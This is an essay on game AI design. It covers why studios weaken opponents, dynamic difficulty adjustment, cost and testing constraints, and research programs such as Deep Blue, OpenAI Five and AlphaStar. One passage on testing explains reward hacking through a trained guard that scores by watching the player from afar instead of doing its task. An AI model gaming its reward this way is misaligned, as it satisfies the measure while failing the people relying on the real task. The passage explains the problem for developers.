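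Slow projectiles weaken an enemy more openly. In *Doom*, a bullet hits instantly, but an imp's fireball takes time to cross a room. If it travels at 10 metres a second, a player 20 metres away has two seconds to step aside. The imp can aim perfectly at where the player is standing and still miss, and the player gets the credit for dodging.

Racing games often use rubber-banding, a catch-up rule that makes computer-controlled cars speed up when they fall too far behind the player and slow down when they get too far ahead. This keeps races close, but players notice it, which spoils their pride in winning and makes them suspicious when they lose. Some exploit it by driving slowly until the end of the race and then sprinting.

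*Mario Kart* has a catch-up rule that players can see. Drivers collect items from boxes, and those at the back get better ones, such as a bullet that carries them to the middle of the pack. Johnson thinks players accept the rule because it applies to everyone, so they know they will get the same help if they fall behind.

### Dynamic difficulty adjustment

Rubber-banding is a simple form of dynamic difficulty adjustment, in which a program makes the game easier or harder during play depending on how the player is doing. Hunicke and Chapman's *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games* describes a more careful version called Hamlet, which they built into *Half-Life*. Hamlet estimates the chance that the player is about to run out of health.

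Suppose the player loses μ points of health a second on average, with a standard deviation of σ, which measures how much the loss varies. If the hits are independent, the total loss over t seconds roughly follows a bell curve with mean μt and standard deviation σ√t. For a player who has z points left, the chance of running out is

P = 1 − Φ((z − μt) / (σ√t))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value.

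Hunicke and Chapman give the example of a player with 45 per cent health who faces four enemies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she loses an average of 2 points of health a second, with a standard deviation of 5, in a fight that lasts 16 seconds. Her expected loss is 32 points, with a standard deviation of 20. She would run out of health if she lost 13 points more than expected, which is 0.65 standard deviations and has a probability of about 26 per cent.

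A simple rule might be to help whenever the chance is above 20 per cent. The program leaves a health pack worth 25 points in her path. She now has 70 points and the chance falls to about 3 per cent, so the program does nothing more.

Hamlet was designed to intervene less readily than this. Under its "comfort zone" policy, players would stay at around 50 per cent health, with occasional dips to 25, and the program would weaken enemies only if they repeatedly overwhelmed the player. A "discomfort zone" for experts would keep them at 15 or 20 per cent most of the time. The program could change enemies already in the fight, which works at once but can look odd if their aim suddenly gets worse. It could also change enemies yet to appear, which is harder to notice but less certain to work. Hunicke and Chapman planned to test the system on players wearing heart-rate monitors but report no results,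 so their paper doesn't show whether people enjoy the adjusted game more.

### Do players want stronger opponents?

Developers who deliberately weaken their characters may see little reason to make them stronger. Joel Bylos of the studio Funcom, interviewed for TechRadar's *Can game developers save AI?*, said that opponents had stagnated because "players don't really want the AI to be too clever". Frank Savage, another developer, said it was easy to write an AI that wins every time. These remarks suggest that extra strength is wasted, because players want to win and a stronger program makes them lose.

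*Difficulty-skill balance does not affect engagement and enjoyment* (Cutting, Deterding and colleagues, 2023) tested how much winning matters. In the study, 311 people played a short board game against a program secretly set to aim for a 15-point loss in the easy version, a draw in the balanced version, and a 15-point win in the hard version. After two games, the players filled in an enjoyment questionnaire and could choose to play again.

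| Version | Player won | Drew | Player lost | Average enjoyment score | Chose to play again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100% | 0% | 0% | 39.3 | 20% |
| Balanced | 12.8% | 23.9% | 63.3% | 38.2 | 29% |
| Hard | 5.9% | 0% | 94.1% | 37.5 | 30% |

Neither enjoyment nor the wish to play again differed significantly between the groups, even though some people almost always lost and others always won. This counts against the idea that players simply want to win, but only for a first encounter. The participants were new to the game, played for about seven minutes, and were paid to take part. People who lose regularly over a month may feel differently.

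People also respond better to human opponents than to computer ones. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, combined 25 comparisons from nine studies and found a difference of 0.63 standard deviations, or 0.44 for motivation alone. Ito attributes the difference to players knowing that the opponent is a computer. This must be right for several of the studies, in which a program secretly played the "human" too. But 14 of the 25 comparisons, including the largest differences, come from two studies in which the human opponents were real and may have played differently. Ito leaves open whether the computer's strength changes the result. People enjoy playing against humans, who try to win, so an opponent's wish to win can't be what puts players off.

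The second premise, that a stronger program makes players lose, is wrong because a program that can win doesn't have to. The opponent in the board-game experiment used a Monte Carlo method, like one of the strategy-game opponents described earlier, but Cutting and colleagues had it prefer moves that led to a chosen score instead of to victory. If three moves would probably leave the player 12 points ahead, 2 behind and 20 behind, a program aiming for a draw picks the second. In every version, the median result was within three points of the target. A weak program could not have done this, because steering a game to a chosen score takes skill.

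Most of the developers at Woodcock's 1997 discussion built an expert opponent first and then altered it for beginners. Altering it is harder than it sounds. In an article quoted in Slashdot's *Believable Stupidity In Game AI*, Mick West, co-founder of the studio Neversoft, warns that a chess program weakened in the obvious way, by making it calculate less, makes mistakes so stupid that no human would make them.

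West's own first game had the opposite problem. In *Steve Davis World Snooker*, the computer chose the most valuable ball it could pot and hit it perfectly. For the easy level, West added a random error to the angle. Isegoria's *The AI's Too Good* (2009) reproduces his account, in which the clients complained that the easy opponent was still too good because it always seemed to leave the white ball in a clever position for the next shot. The program never considered where the white ball would end up, but it could pot from almost anywhere, so every position looked good.

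A strong program can be unpleasant to play at full strength, which is a reason for it to offer weaker levels too. Fan Hui, the European Go champion, lost five games in a row to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Heaven (2016), in *Cleverness isn’t everything for a gaming artificial intelligence*, reports that he compared the experience to playing against a wall. Only a strong program can offer suitable levels for everyone from beginners to champions.

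Players of strategy games often complain that the computer is too weak. *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (Johnson, 2010) quotes the journalist Tom Chick on *Empire: Total War* (2009). Chick disliked the game while learning it, grew fond of it as he began to understand it, and lost interest once he saw that the computer played badly. For example, it couldn't coordinate ships and soldiers well enough to invade by sea, so a player who knew this could leave the coast undefended.

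Johnson argues that cheating can't fix such a weakness. Extra gold would give the computer more soldiers, but they still couldn't cross the water, and the player would still have no reason to guard the coast. *Rise of Nations* (2003) instead has a rule that turns soldiers into boats when they reach the shore and back into soldiers on the other side, so neither the computer nor the player has to organise transport.

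Players may also discover a cheat. John Laird told the Los Angeles Times that game programmers follow the rule "Cheat as long as you can't get caught", and gave the example of *Age of Empires*, whose AI gives itself extra resources. There is little good evidence on how much discovery harms a game. *When AI Deceives* (Yang, 2026) analysed 160,835 player reviews of *Baldur's Gate 3*, posted in the four weeks after each of its updates. The share of reviews that mentioned deception ranged from about 2 to 6 per cent, and Yang estimates that the share of positive reviews was about 0.4 percentage points lower at the top of that range than at the bottom.

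This is a tiny effect, and "deception" here includes plot twists and characters who lie, which many players enjoy. The calculation is also doubtful because it adjusts separately for every update, which should cancel out any measure that is the same for all reviews of that update. The reactions to *Civilization* are more informative, though they come from one developer's memory. Knowing that a game adjusts itself doesn't have to spoil it. Players who believed that *Don't Starve* had an adaptive AI, which it didn't, were more immersed.

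The argument against stronger opponents therefore works best for shooting games, where perfect aim is easy to program and unwelcome to players, but fails for strategy games, where playing well is difficult and players notice when the computer can't. In Designer Notes' *Playing to Lose*, a 2008 talk, Johnson placed *Civilization* between games that need "good" AI and games that need "fun" AI.

It is less clear whether stronger opponents help a game sell. The developers in 1997 often made fun of *Command & Conquer* (1995), a strategy game whose harvesting vehicles drove into enemy camps and got destroyed. They thought that a rule as simple as running away when shot at would have helped. One of them then pointed out that the game had sold more than four million copies. A player like Chick has to play for many hours to discover that the computer is weak, and by then has already paid for the game.

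## Why studios kept simple methods: cost, testing and authorial control

A studio may have good reasons to keep simple methods even when it knows they produce weak opponents. Developers who defend hand-written rules usually make four claims: games have little computing time to spare for AI, designers must control how characters behave, testers must be able to check that behavior before release, and better AI would sell few extra copies. These claims must be judged separately, because a studio with plenty of computing time might still want control, and one that could sell more copies with cleverer opponents might still be unable to test them.

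### Computing time

At thirty redraws a second, a game has about 33 milliseconds for everything it does between one and the next. An AI programmer who gets 3 per cent of the processor therefore has one millisecond for all the characters together. Steven Woodcock asked the developers at his conference discussions what share they got:

| Discussion | Share of the processor for AI |
|---|---|
| 27 April 1997 | 1–5%, about 3% on average |
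| 28 April 1997 | 5–10% |
| 29 April 1997 | About 5% in real-time games, 10% in turn-based games |
| 1998 | 10% |
| 1999 | 10% |
| 2000 | 25% |

The 1997 figures come from Woodcock's report on that year's sessions, which also lists two exceptions: *X-COM 3*, which used 25 per cent, and *Creatures*, a showcase for characters that learn, which used about half. The later figures come from his 1999 article in *Game Developer* and his article on the 2000 conference.

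Developers at the first of these sessions agreed that 10 per cent would be ideal. The average reached that level a year later, and in 1999 nobody who answered said they had too little. In 2000 Woodcock declared the resource battle largely over. He called the latest rise, from 10 to 25 per cent, a 250 per cent increase, but it is an increase of 150 per cent.

Processors were getting faster too. Five per cent of a 200-megahertz Pentium is 10 million cycles a second, and 25 per cent of a 400-megahertz Pentium III is 100 million. The polls are rough, because different people answered each year and reported their own figures, but an AI programmer in 2000 probably had at least ten times as much computing power as one in 1997.

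Developers lost interest in more complicated methods even as computing time became less scarce, which suggests that the shortage was not what had held them back. In 1999 about a fifth of the people at Woodcock's discussions were experimenting with neural networks, which learn by adjusting numerical weights. A year later interest was waning, and nobody was using genetic algorithms, which breed and mutate candidate solutions and keep the best. Developers said that state machines and rules were better understood and worked "well enough".

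Turn-based games can give AI more processor time, because players expect to wait while the computer takes its turn. Some developers gave AI almost the whole processor, and admitted that this made play deeper but not always better. Activision's turn-based *Call to Power* (1999) still relied on fuzzy state machines, whose conditions can be partly true. Its developers chose them because they could give each civilisation its own personality by adjusting a few thresholds, without writing special code for each.

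Studios kept using simple methods as hardware improved. Steve Rabin, a Nintendo developer who edited a series of books on game AI, told a Stanford conference that processors were getting more powerful but developers hadn't found a strong AI use for the extra power (Kline, 2008, *Stanford conference explores the state of AI*). The guards in Ubisoft's *Far Cry* series have three main states: idle, alert and combat. Lane (2015), in *It’s commonly believed that video game AI has barely improved since the 1990s*, calls these essentially identical to the states in *Thief*, a stealth game from 1998. Behaviour trees and utility systems were still mainstream in 2026.

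Limited computing power does explain why studios rejected some methods. In 1999 developers complained that genetic algorithms used too much processing time and learned too slowly to be useful. The problem remained twenty years later. For *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time* (2020), Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann interviewed 17 people who make characters and bots, seven of them at big-budget studios, four at independent ones and six at industrial research labs. An engineer on a sports game had three milliseconds to choose actions for 24 opponents, or an eighth of a millisecond each, on hardware that was seven years old. If the game redrew the screen thirty times a second and the engineer had three milliseconds per redraw, that was 9 per cent of the available time, about the same share that developers had reported in 1998. Another engineer chose a utility system over neural networks because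 of such limits.

An eighth of a millisecond per character is too little time to run a large neural network or a long search. But a guard with three states uses only a tiny part of that time, so the time limit can't be the reason he has only three.

### Training on an unfinished game

With reinforcement learning, a studio can do most of the computing on its own machines before release, but it may run short of time there as well. One engineer told Jacob and colleagues that his program could collect only five samples a second. A sample is a record of one situation, what the program did in it, and what reward followed. Five a second comes to

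5 × 60 × 60 × 24 = 432,000 samples a day.

At that rate, five million samples take nearly 12 days. The engineer talked about needing a couple of million samples and a couple of weeks. Two million would take less than five days, so he was either rounding loosely or allowing for interruptions.

Researchers often avoid this delay by using simple games that run much faster than normal. The engineers in the study couldn't speed up their games because their computers weren't powerful enough and the games' physics became unreliable at higher speeds. Instead, they ran many copies at once. Fifty copies would collect 250 samples a second and reach five million in about five and a half hours.

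However, the copies were all of an unfinished game. Memory leaks and network faults stopped the training, and sometimes the player's attacks didn't work, so the program couldn't learn to use them. The engineers also replaced their first system for spreading the training across machines because it was too complicated, and then found bugs in the second.

Any AI is hard to develop for an unfinished game, but hand-written AI can be quicker to change than trained AI. Developers in 1999 said they could do little testing until much of the game's engine was running, and Nareyek compared the job in ACM Queue to shooting at a fast-moving target, because the features and schedule keep changing. If a designer doubles the range of a rifle, a programmer can update a hand-written guard's shooting distance in a minute, whereas a trained guard may need to learn again. At nearly 12 days a run, a team that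 trains one version at a time can finish only seven runs in twelve weeks. For one designer in the study, each attempt took days and the team could run only one at a time, which limited how many ideas they could try.

This is a better reason to use simple methods than the limited processing time on the player's machine. It is also easier to overcome with money, because a studio can rent more computers, though it can't easily buy its way to a finished version of its own game.

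### Authorial control and reactivity

Authorial control is a designer's power to decide and adjust what a character will do. Reactivity is the character's ability to sense what is happening and choose a suitable action. Dill argues that a game can have both, but a reactive character is harder to control. Instead of changing the character's actions directly, the developer has to work out how each change will affect its decisions.

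As a state machine, the warehouse guard flees when his health falls below 25 per cent. A designer who finds him too timid can lower that threshold to 15 per cent, and it will apply wherever the player is.

In the utility version, fleeing scores 1 − h, where h is health, and shooting scores 1 − d, where d is distance as a fraction of 40 metres. With a full magazine, he flees below 25 per cent health if the player is 10 metres away, and below 50 per cent if the player is 20 metres away. Suppose the designer wants him to flee later at 20 metres and changes the formula for fleeing to (1 − h)². He now flees below 29 per cent at that distance, but the change also lowers the threshold at 10 metres to 13 per cent, which the designer did not intend.

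The utility guard takes distance into account without an extra rule, but the designer has to deal with side effects. No single number controls when a trained guard flees. The designer can increase the reward for survival, retrain him and see what he does. Dill thinks it is much harder to be sure of getting the desired result when a learning algorithm controls behavior. He wrote in 2013 that very few games had used machine learning for their core AI.

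The balance he recommends between scripting and reactivity depends on the game. Strategy games and *The Sims* need a lot of reactivity, while *World of Warcraft* deliberately uses scripted, predictable enemies. A behaviour tree lets developers mix the two, because each decision can use whatever method suits it.

Small amounts of unpredictability can spoil a carefully planned level. Game Developer reports that some studios tried artificial life, a group of techniques in which complex behaviour arises from simple rules, but gave it up because they couldn't predict what a character would do. It annoyed producers that a guard would only "usually" be at the bottom of the stairs to raise the alarm. A stealth level may need five guards in place at once, and if each is independently there 90 per cent of the time, all five will be there in only 59 per cent of games.

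The game developer Chris Hecker argues in *My AIIDE 2010 Lecture on Game AI* that "AI programming is game design", and that researchers have had almost no influence on the industry because they don't accept this. On this view, a guard's tendency to flee is part of the level's design, like the position of a door, so a designer wouldn't leave it to an algorithm.

Seven of the 17 people that Jacob and colleagues interviewed stressed the importance of control. The interviews were open-ended, so the other ten may have agreed without saying so. But hand-written behaviour gives control to whoever writes it, and that may not be the designer. One designer at a big-budget studio worked with ordinary behaviour trees and still felt powerless, because company policy was to put most of the logic into blocks of code that only engineers could write. The designer could rearrange the blocks but had to ask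 an engineer for almost anything else.

Designers can also learn to work less directly. One struggled with a utility system until they realised they were trying to make it behave like a script. Another, who used reinforcement learning, felt that it distanced the designer from the game. But they described the new job as providing "the props for today's episode" instead of working out the details of each character.

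Designers need control most when the best action isn't the one they want. Two engineers at big-budget studios said that bots for novices were harder to design than bots for experts. A bot for experts can try to win, but a bot for novices has to make mistakes that are easy to exploit and still interesting. It also can't use all the tricks available to other enemies. A monster in a story can throw slow projectiles, but a bot that stands in for a human has to use the same weapons as everyone else, so the developers add errors to its aim. Reinforcement learning is better suited to bots for experts, because wins are easier to reward than interesting mistakes.

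If studios care about control, they should accept machine learning first where designers don't mind exactly what happens, such as in movement. A designer who decides when an enemy attacks may not care where it puts its feet. The use of machine learning for movement in *ARC Raiders* fits this prediction.

### Testing before release

Programmers usually have to reproduce a bug to fix it. At the 1999 discussions, developers joked about how hard this would be with a character that keeps learning after release, since it behaves differently in every game. Most of those who were trying neural networks planned to train them during development and freeze them before release. The character then couldn't learn from the player, but it also couldn't get worse after the game was sold. One developer of a sports game wanted to keep the learning and give players a button to reset it.

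Freezing a network solves much of the problem. It then gives the same answer to the same input, so testers can replay a mistake if the game has recorded any random choices. Finding the cause is still hard. If a state-machine guard ignores a player who is shooting at him, the programmer can look up which state the guard was in and which condition failed. In a neural network, the cause may be spread over thousands of weights, and retraining may change behaviour that testers have already approved. Nareyek complained in ACM Queue that methods from universities were similarly hard to analyse, test thoroughly and make more enjoyable.

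Dill thinks simplicity matters because nobody gets a character right the first time. Developers test the character, fix the worst problem and test again, and each fix can cause a new fault elsewhere. He quotes a saying attributed to Brian Kernighan, who helped develop the Unix operating system, that debugging is twice as hard as writing a program, so a programmer who writes the cleverest code they can is not clever enough to debug it. With a simple algorithm, a developer can keep more of the AI in mind and foresee more side effects.

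A simple algorithm can produce a character that is very hard to test. The *Halo 2* team had thousands of settings to maintain, and the people Jacob and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble. One engineer said a utility system could easily go wrong if somebody changed one setting without matching changes elsewhere. Another had to extend such a system from tens of creatures to hundreds, and often couldn't see whether a change had made any difference. At one studio, developers put a huge boss monster on a map designed for small creatures, where it stood still and looked stupid because it couldn't reach the player. They had to write extra code to make it back away and lure the player out.

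Testers can't easily tell what counts as a fault. One designer warned that they might report unusual behaviour as a bug when it was what the designer wanted, so designers also had to test characters themselves. Independent studios often had no separate testers. Some teams automated simple checks, such as whether a creature could find its way around. But one engineer had to abandon checks such as whether a character had jumped, because the game was too open-ended for the results to be very useful.

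Testing took even more work for teams that used reinforcement learning. A graph might show the reward rising while the program exploited a loophole instead of doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, a guard who earns a point for every second he can see the player may learn to score well by standing at a distance and watching. The teams therefore had to keep watching recordings or playing against the program to see what it had learned.

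The need for testing is a strong argument against characters that learn after release, but a weaker one against networks that a studio stops training before release. Hand-written characters are easier to fix than learned ones while their code is small, but they lose some of that advantage as the code grows.

### What better AI is worth to a studio

Nareyek wrote in ACM Queue that players rank AI highly when they choose a game, but a beautiful sunset is easier to sell than an opponent's clever reasoning. Publishers and journalists see early demonstrations, which need one or two impressive moments. An opponent that behaves sensibly for forty hours is much harder to show. AI also depends on the details of the rest of the game, so studios often add it when little time remains. Developers in 1999 reported compromising to meet release dates, especially before Christmas.

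Bad AI can hurt a game more than good AI helps it. In Woodcock's report on the 1997 discussions, developers expected a stupid opponent to get bad reviews, but thought a clever one might go unnoticed in a game people mostly played against each other. This would lead a studio to fix the AI's embarrassing mistakes and then stop improving it. Jacob and colleagues mention two games based on the *Alien* films. *Aliens: Colonial Marines* (2013) got bad reviews because its enemies barely noticed the player, while the single hunting creature in *Alien: Isolation* (2014) was central to that game's success. But the two games differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much the AI affected sales.

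A small increase in sales could pay for better AI in a successful game. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that two more AI programmers cost a studio $300,000 for a year, and that it earns $20 from each copy. It would need to sell 15,000 more copies to cover the cost. That is less than 0.4 per cent of the more than four million copies *Command & Conquer* sold, but 30 per cent of the sales of a game that sells 50,000. A studio has to pay the programmers before it knows how well the game will sell, and if their work makes the game miss Christmas, it could lose much more than the two salaries.

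Researchers repeatedly expected the market to change. John Laird, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, blamed weak game AI on development costs and limited processing power, and expected the emphasis to shift away from graphics within two to three years. According to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Electric Dreams, Part 1*, he was still waiting five years after making a similar prediction. He told *The Economist* that graphics were "topping out" and asked what would improve games next.

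Nareyek hoped that online worlds might give studios a reason to build better AI, because their players regularly decide whether to keep paying and have time to discover an opponent's weaknesses. Yet *World of Warcraft*, a subscription game, used heavily scripted enemies. Its players come back partly to learn the enemies' patterns and to play with other people, so spending more time with an opponent doesn't necessarily make them want a cleverer one.

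The claim that better AI sells few extra copies is plausible, but the evidence for it is poor, consisting mostly of developers' impressions and examples of successful games with weak opponents. A proper test would need two versions of the same game that differed only in their AI, and a studio has little reason to sell the worse one.

### Why researchers and studios seldom work together

Universities could in principle take the risks that studios avoid. Julian Togelius, an academic who works on AI and games, lists the obstacles to collaboration in *Why academics and game industry don't collaborate on AI* (2014). Some researchers only want games as a place to test their methods. Others want to help studios but can't get the code and data they need, because companies keep them secret. Researchers rarely attend the developers' main conference, which is expensive and gives them no way to publish,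 and developers see little use in academic conferences. Togelius also blames snobbery on both sides.

Funding and career incentives make this worse. Governments would rather pay for research on cancer or terrorism than on games, and game companies seldom plan far enough ahead to pay for it themselves. Togelius says that researchers want "crazy long-term stuff" while developers want "safe short-term stuff". A researcher earns credit for publishing a new method, but little for the tedious work of turning it into something a studio can use. A developer who spends months on a method that fails may lose their job if the next game doesn't sell.

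*Optimists at Heart* (Cook, 2022) gives some support to this picture. Cook asked researchers who had recently published papers on game AI what motivated them, and 27 replied. On a scale from 1 to 5, personal interest averaged 4.7 and commercialisation 1.93. Cook warns that the sample is small, and people may not like to admit they want money. The low score for commercialisation also doesn't mean researchers are indifferent to games, since several said they hoped developers would use their work.

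Researchers often justified their work by saying that it would save developers time or money, but Cook had never seen a paper on game AI that showed automation doing so. He repeats a developers' joke that programs that generate parts of a game let a studio make twice as much content in twice as much time. A studio that keeps its state machines may be cautious, but it can also fairly say that nobody has shown what it would save by switching.

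### Were the games designed not to need AI?

Togelius also complains that studios often design big-budget games in familiar genres "so as not to need much (interesting) AI", and asks why researchers should try to solve AI problems in those games. If a studio designs levels, weapons and rules to suit a simple guard, a cleverer guard will add little, so the studio can't use this as evidence that players don't value intelligence.

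Developers' accounts support him. A designer in the study by Jacob and colleagues said that an enemy's role was often to die without spoiling the player's immersion, so the player had to be able to predict what it would do next. Some of the strategy developers at the 1999 discussions thought elaborate planning was wasted if players couldn't see the opponent's forces. They preferred to cheat by placing a tank behind the player's lines at a bad moment and letting the player imagine the plan. Rabin, a game developer, thought that AI was "still allowed to suck" partly because many games didn't need anything better, and partly because designers often didn't know what it could do.

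A developer could reply that removing the need for AI is good design. *Rise of Nations* lost nothing most players would miss when its designers left out transport ships. But not every studio did this. In *Empire: Total War*, the computer still needed to invade by sea and couldn't.

The complaint is most convincing when applied to sales. Sales of shooting games with short-lived enemies suggest that better AI would add little to such games, but they don't measure how many people would buy a game whose main attraction was its characters' intelligence. Studios made a few games like that, including *Creatures* and *Black & White*, but a publisher with a successful series had little reason to try.

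Togelius therefore advises researchers to look to independent studios and new genres, or to make games themselves and release them even if they are imperfect. Hecker also wants researchers to make games, but he sets a higher standard. He wants games that the public can download, that the makers have tested on players, and that people find compelling. He has no interest in small projects that only the researchers' own students play.

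## Playing strength: what research programs are built to do

Researchers who build programs to win games judge them by playing strength, meaning how often they win and against whom. Their target is much clearer than a game designer's, because they can count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and design a program to maximize its total.

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, and researchers use them for programs too. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

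1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. Only the difference between two ratings matters, so a rating means little to someone who doesn't know which other players it is measured against.

A program built only to win avoids many of the constraints on a commercial opponent. It doesn't need an easy setting, it can run on a roomful of machines, and its makers can shut it down after the match.

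### Deep Blue and game-tree search

Deep Blue found its chess moves by game-tree search, which means trying out moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. The same method works in a much smaller game, where two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of four, and whoever takes the last counter wins. If the program goes first and takes two, the opponent can take the other two and win. The program therefore takes one, because the opponent then has to leave one or two counters, and the program can take whatever is left.

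The search assumes that the opponent will find the best reply, so one winning reply is enough to reject a move. Once the program finds that taking two counters lets the opponent win at once, it can skip the opponent's other replies to that move, a shortcut programmers call pruning.

Chess is far too big to search to the end. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) gives figures of about 35 legal moves in a position and 80 moves in a game, which makes 35^80 possible games, a number with 124 digits. Even six moves ahead there are 1.8 billion sequences. A chess program therefore has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate how good each position is.

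*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports that human experts helped write Deep Blue's estimates. IBM also built special hardware for the search and added a database of openings and endgames. Kasparov beat an earlier version 4–2 in 1996, then lost the 1997 match 3½–2½. In one respect, Deep Blue was more like the warehouse guard than like later champions, because people had written by hand what counted as good. This worked less well for Go, where a position has about 250 legal moves and nobody could write a reliable estimate of who was winning.

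### Learning by self-play

In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself and becomes more likely to choose the moves that led to wins. The four counters can show this too. Suppose the program and its copy both start by choosing at random. The table gives each move's chance of winning at that stage and after both have learned to take two counters when two are left.

| Counters left | Move | Wins when both play at random | Wins once both have learned to take the last two |
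|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Take one | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | Take two | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | Take one | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | Take two | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Take one | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Take two | 100% | 100% |

Suppose each win raises the chance of the chosen opening move by 0.1 percentage points, and each loss lowers it by the same amount. In 200 random games, the program opens by taking one counter about 100 times. It wins 75 of those games and loses 25, a gain of 5 points. It takes two counters in the other 100 and wins half of them, so that move gains nothing. The chance of opening with one counter rises from 50 to 55 per cent.

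The difference is small because a careless opponent often fails to exploit the bad opening. But as the program learns to take the last two counters, the copy it plays against learns this too. Taking two at the start then loses every game, so the program learns to avoid it much faster. Nobody has to write down the winning strategy, which is to leave three counters.

Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained the backgammon program TD-Gammon in roughly this way. As Canaan and colleagues recount, it played over a hundred games against leading players in 1991 and 1992, and its last version lost a 40-game series to a former world champion, Bill Robertie, by a single point. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls because of the program. AlphaGo combined self-play with search and records of professional games, and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without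 any human games and beat AlphaGo.

Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. A program that plays rock learns to beat itself with paper, then beats paper with scissors, and then returns to rock, even though each version beats the one before it. Many video games have strategies that beat each other in this way.

### OpenAI Five

In *Dota 2*, two teams of five players fight across a large map, each trying to destroy a building in the other's base. Each player controls one hero with special abilities. Much of the map is hidden, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the game, acted 7.5 times a second, or about 20,000 times a game.

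At each step, the program received around 16,000 values, such as each unit's health and position, instead of an image of the game. These values covered nearly everything a human player could have found out. Berner and colleagues left out images because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every image would have multiplied the computing they needed. Five copies of one neural network, with about 159 million adjustable weights, controlled the five heroes.

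The result of a game gives little information about which of its 20,000 decisions were good. The team therefore added smaller rewards for actions such as collecting resources, and subtracted the rewards the other side earned. The program played against its latest version in 80 per cent of games and against older versions in the rest, which makes it less likely to lose the ability to beat old strategies.

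Training began in June 2018 and ran, with interruptions, for ten months. OpenAI (2019) put the total at about 45,000 years of play, or roughly half a billion games of normal length. By the time of its most famous match, the program had used 770 petaflop/s-days of computing, about 7 × 10^22 calculations. That figure covers only adjusting the network, which made up about 30 per cent of the cost. Most of the rest went to playing the games.

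Even with this much computing, OpenAI simplified the game. *Dota 2* had 117 heroes, and the program could handle 17. No hero can appear twice in a game, so 17 heroes can form about 4.9 million pairings of two teams, while 117 can form about 22 quadrillion. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once, and used hand-written rules to choose which items and abilities to buy. Earlier versions had needed more simplifications, such as making the couriers that carry items invulnerable.

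The limit on heroes mattered. OpenAI spent several weeks training the program with up to 25 heroes, and it reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new ones. It did not become good enough in time to face professionals with them.

In August 2018 the program won two games out of three against a strong team that included four former professionals. The humans won the third game after OpenAI let the audience pick bad heroes for the program. Later that month the program lost to professional teams at the game's main tournament. On 13 April 2019, after eight times as much training, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0. OpenAI announced the program's retirement two days later.

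OpenAI let the public look for weaknesses in its Dota 2 program for four days before switching it off. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 competitive games, or 99.4 per cent. Excluding the 3,140 wins in which people abandoned the game, it won 99.0 per cent. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, humans needed 459 games to get their first win. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said nobody had found the easy exploits that hand-written bots suffer from. But one team won ten games in a row, nearly a quarter of all the program's defeats, so that team had probably found something that worked repeatedly.

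### AlphaStar

*StarCraft II* is a strategy game in which each player runs an economy, builds an army and commands it directly, usually against one opponent. DeepMind announced in *AlphaStar* (2019) that its program of the same name had beaten two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. The matches used one map and one of the game's three races (factions), and TLO normally played a different race. The program also saw every visible part of the map at once.

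MaNa then won a live match against a version that had trained for only seven days and had to move a camera around the map as people do. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) attributes the win to MaNa exploiting the program's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly. According to a reader's comment on a repost of the article, MaNa kept threatening the program's base with a flying transport, and the program chased it with three aircraft that couldn't shoot at flying targets, even though it could have built one that could.

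The final version came later in 2019. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, first trained networks to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players from the top 22 per cent. Imitation alone made the program better than 84 per cent of ranked players. Without human games, it hardly learned. In a smaller experiment, a version trained only by self-play got a rating of 149, while the game's own "Very Easy" opponent got 418 and the full method 1,540. A program is very unlikely to find a useful plan by chance when the plan takes thousands of actions in the right order.

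To stop the program cycling through the same strategies, the team set up a league of current and past versions. The main programs played many of their games against the old versions they found hardest to beat. If a program beats an old version in a fraction x of games, the chance of meeting it again is proportional to (1 − x)^p, where p sets how strongly the league favours hard opponents. If p is 2 and the program beats three old versions in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, so it meets them in about 1, 28 and 71 per cent of these games.

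The league also contained "exploiters", programs trained to find weaknesses in the others. Their purpose was to make the main programs fix their faults, so they didn't have to be good all-round players. The researchers found about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that involved an exploiter, but only around 200 among the main programs alone. Twelve programs trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips.

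AlphaStar then played people online under anonymous accounts. Its ratings ranged from 5,835 to 6,275, depending on which race it played. This put it in Grandmaster, the highest league, and above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server, with about 180 people still above it. TLO, who was by then helping the project, was rated 6,336. By the game's formula, AlphaStar playing its best race would have had about a 46 per cent chance of beating him.

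Korzekwa watched recordings posted by players who believed they had faced AlphaStar. The opponent sometimes walled itself into its own base or stuck to a plan that wasn't working. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaStar's anonymous games didn't test how well it would hold up against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for such faults.

### What would make a match fair?

People argued about whether these matches were fair almost as soon as they ended. Canaan and colleagues sort the complaints into seven kinds. Two are about the interface: whether both sides get the same information, and whether they can act in the same ways and at the same speed. The rest are about experience, recorded knowledge such as opening books, computing power, emotions and tiredness, and common sense, such as knowing that dragons are usually dangerous. People may consider a machine's advantage in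 knowledge or nerve unfair even though they would call it skill in a human.

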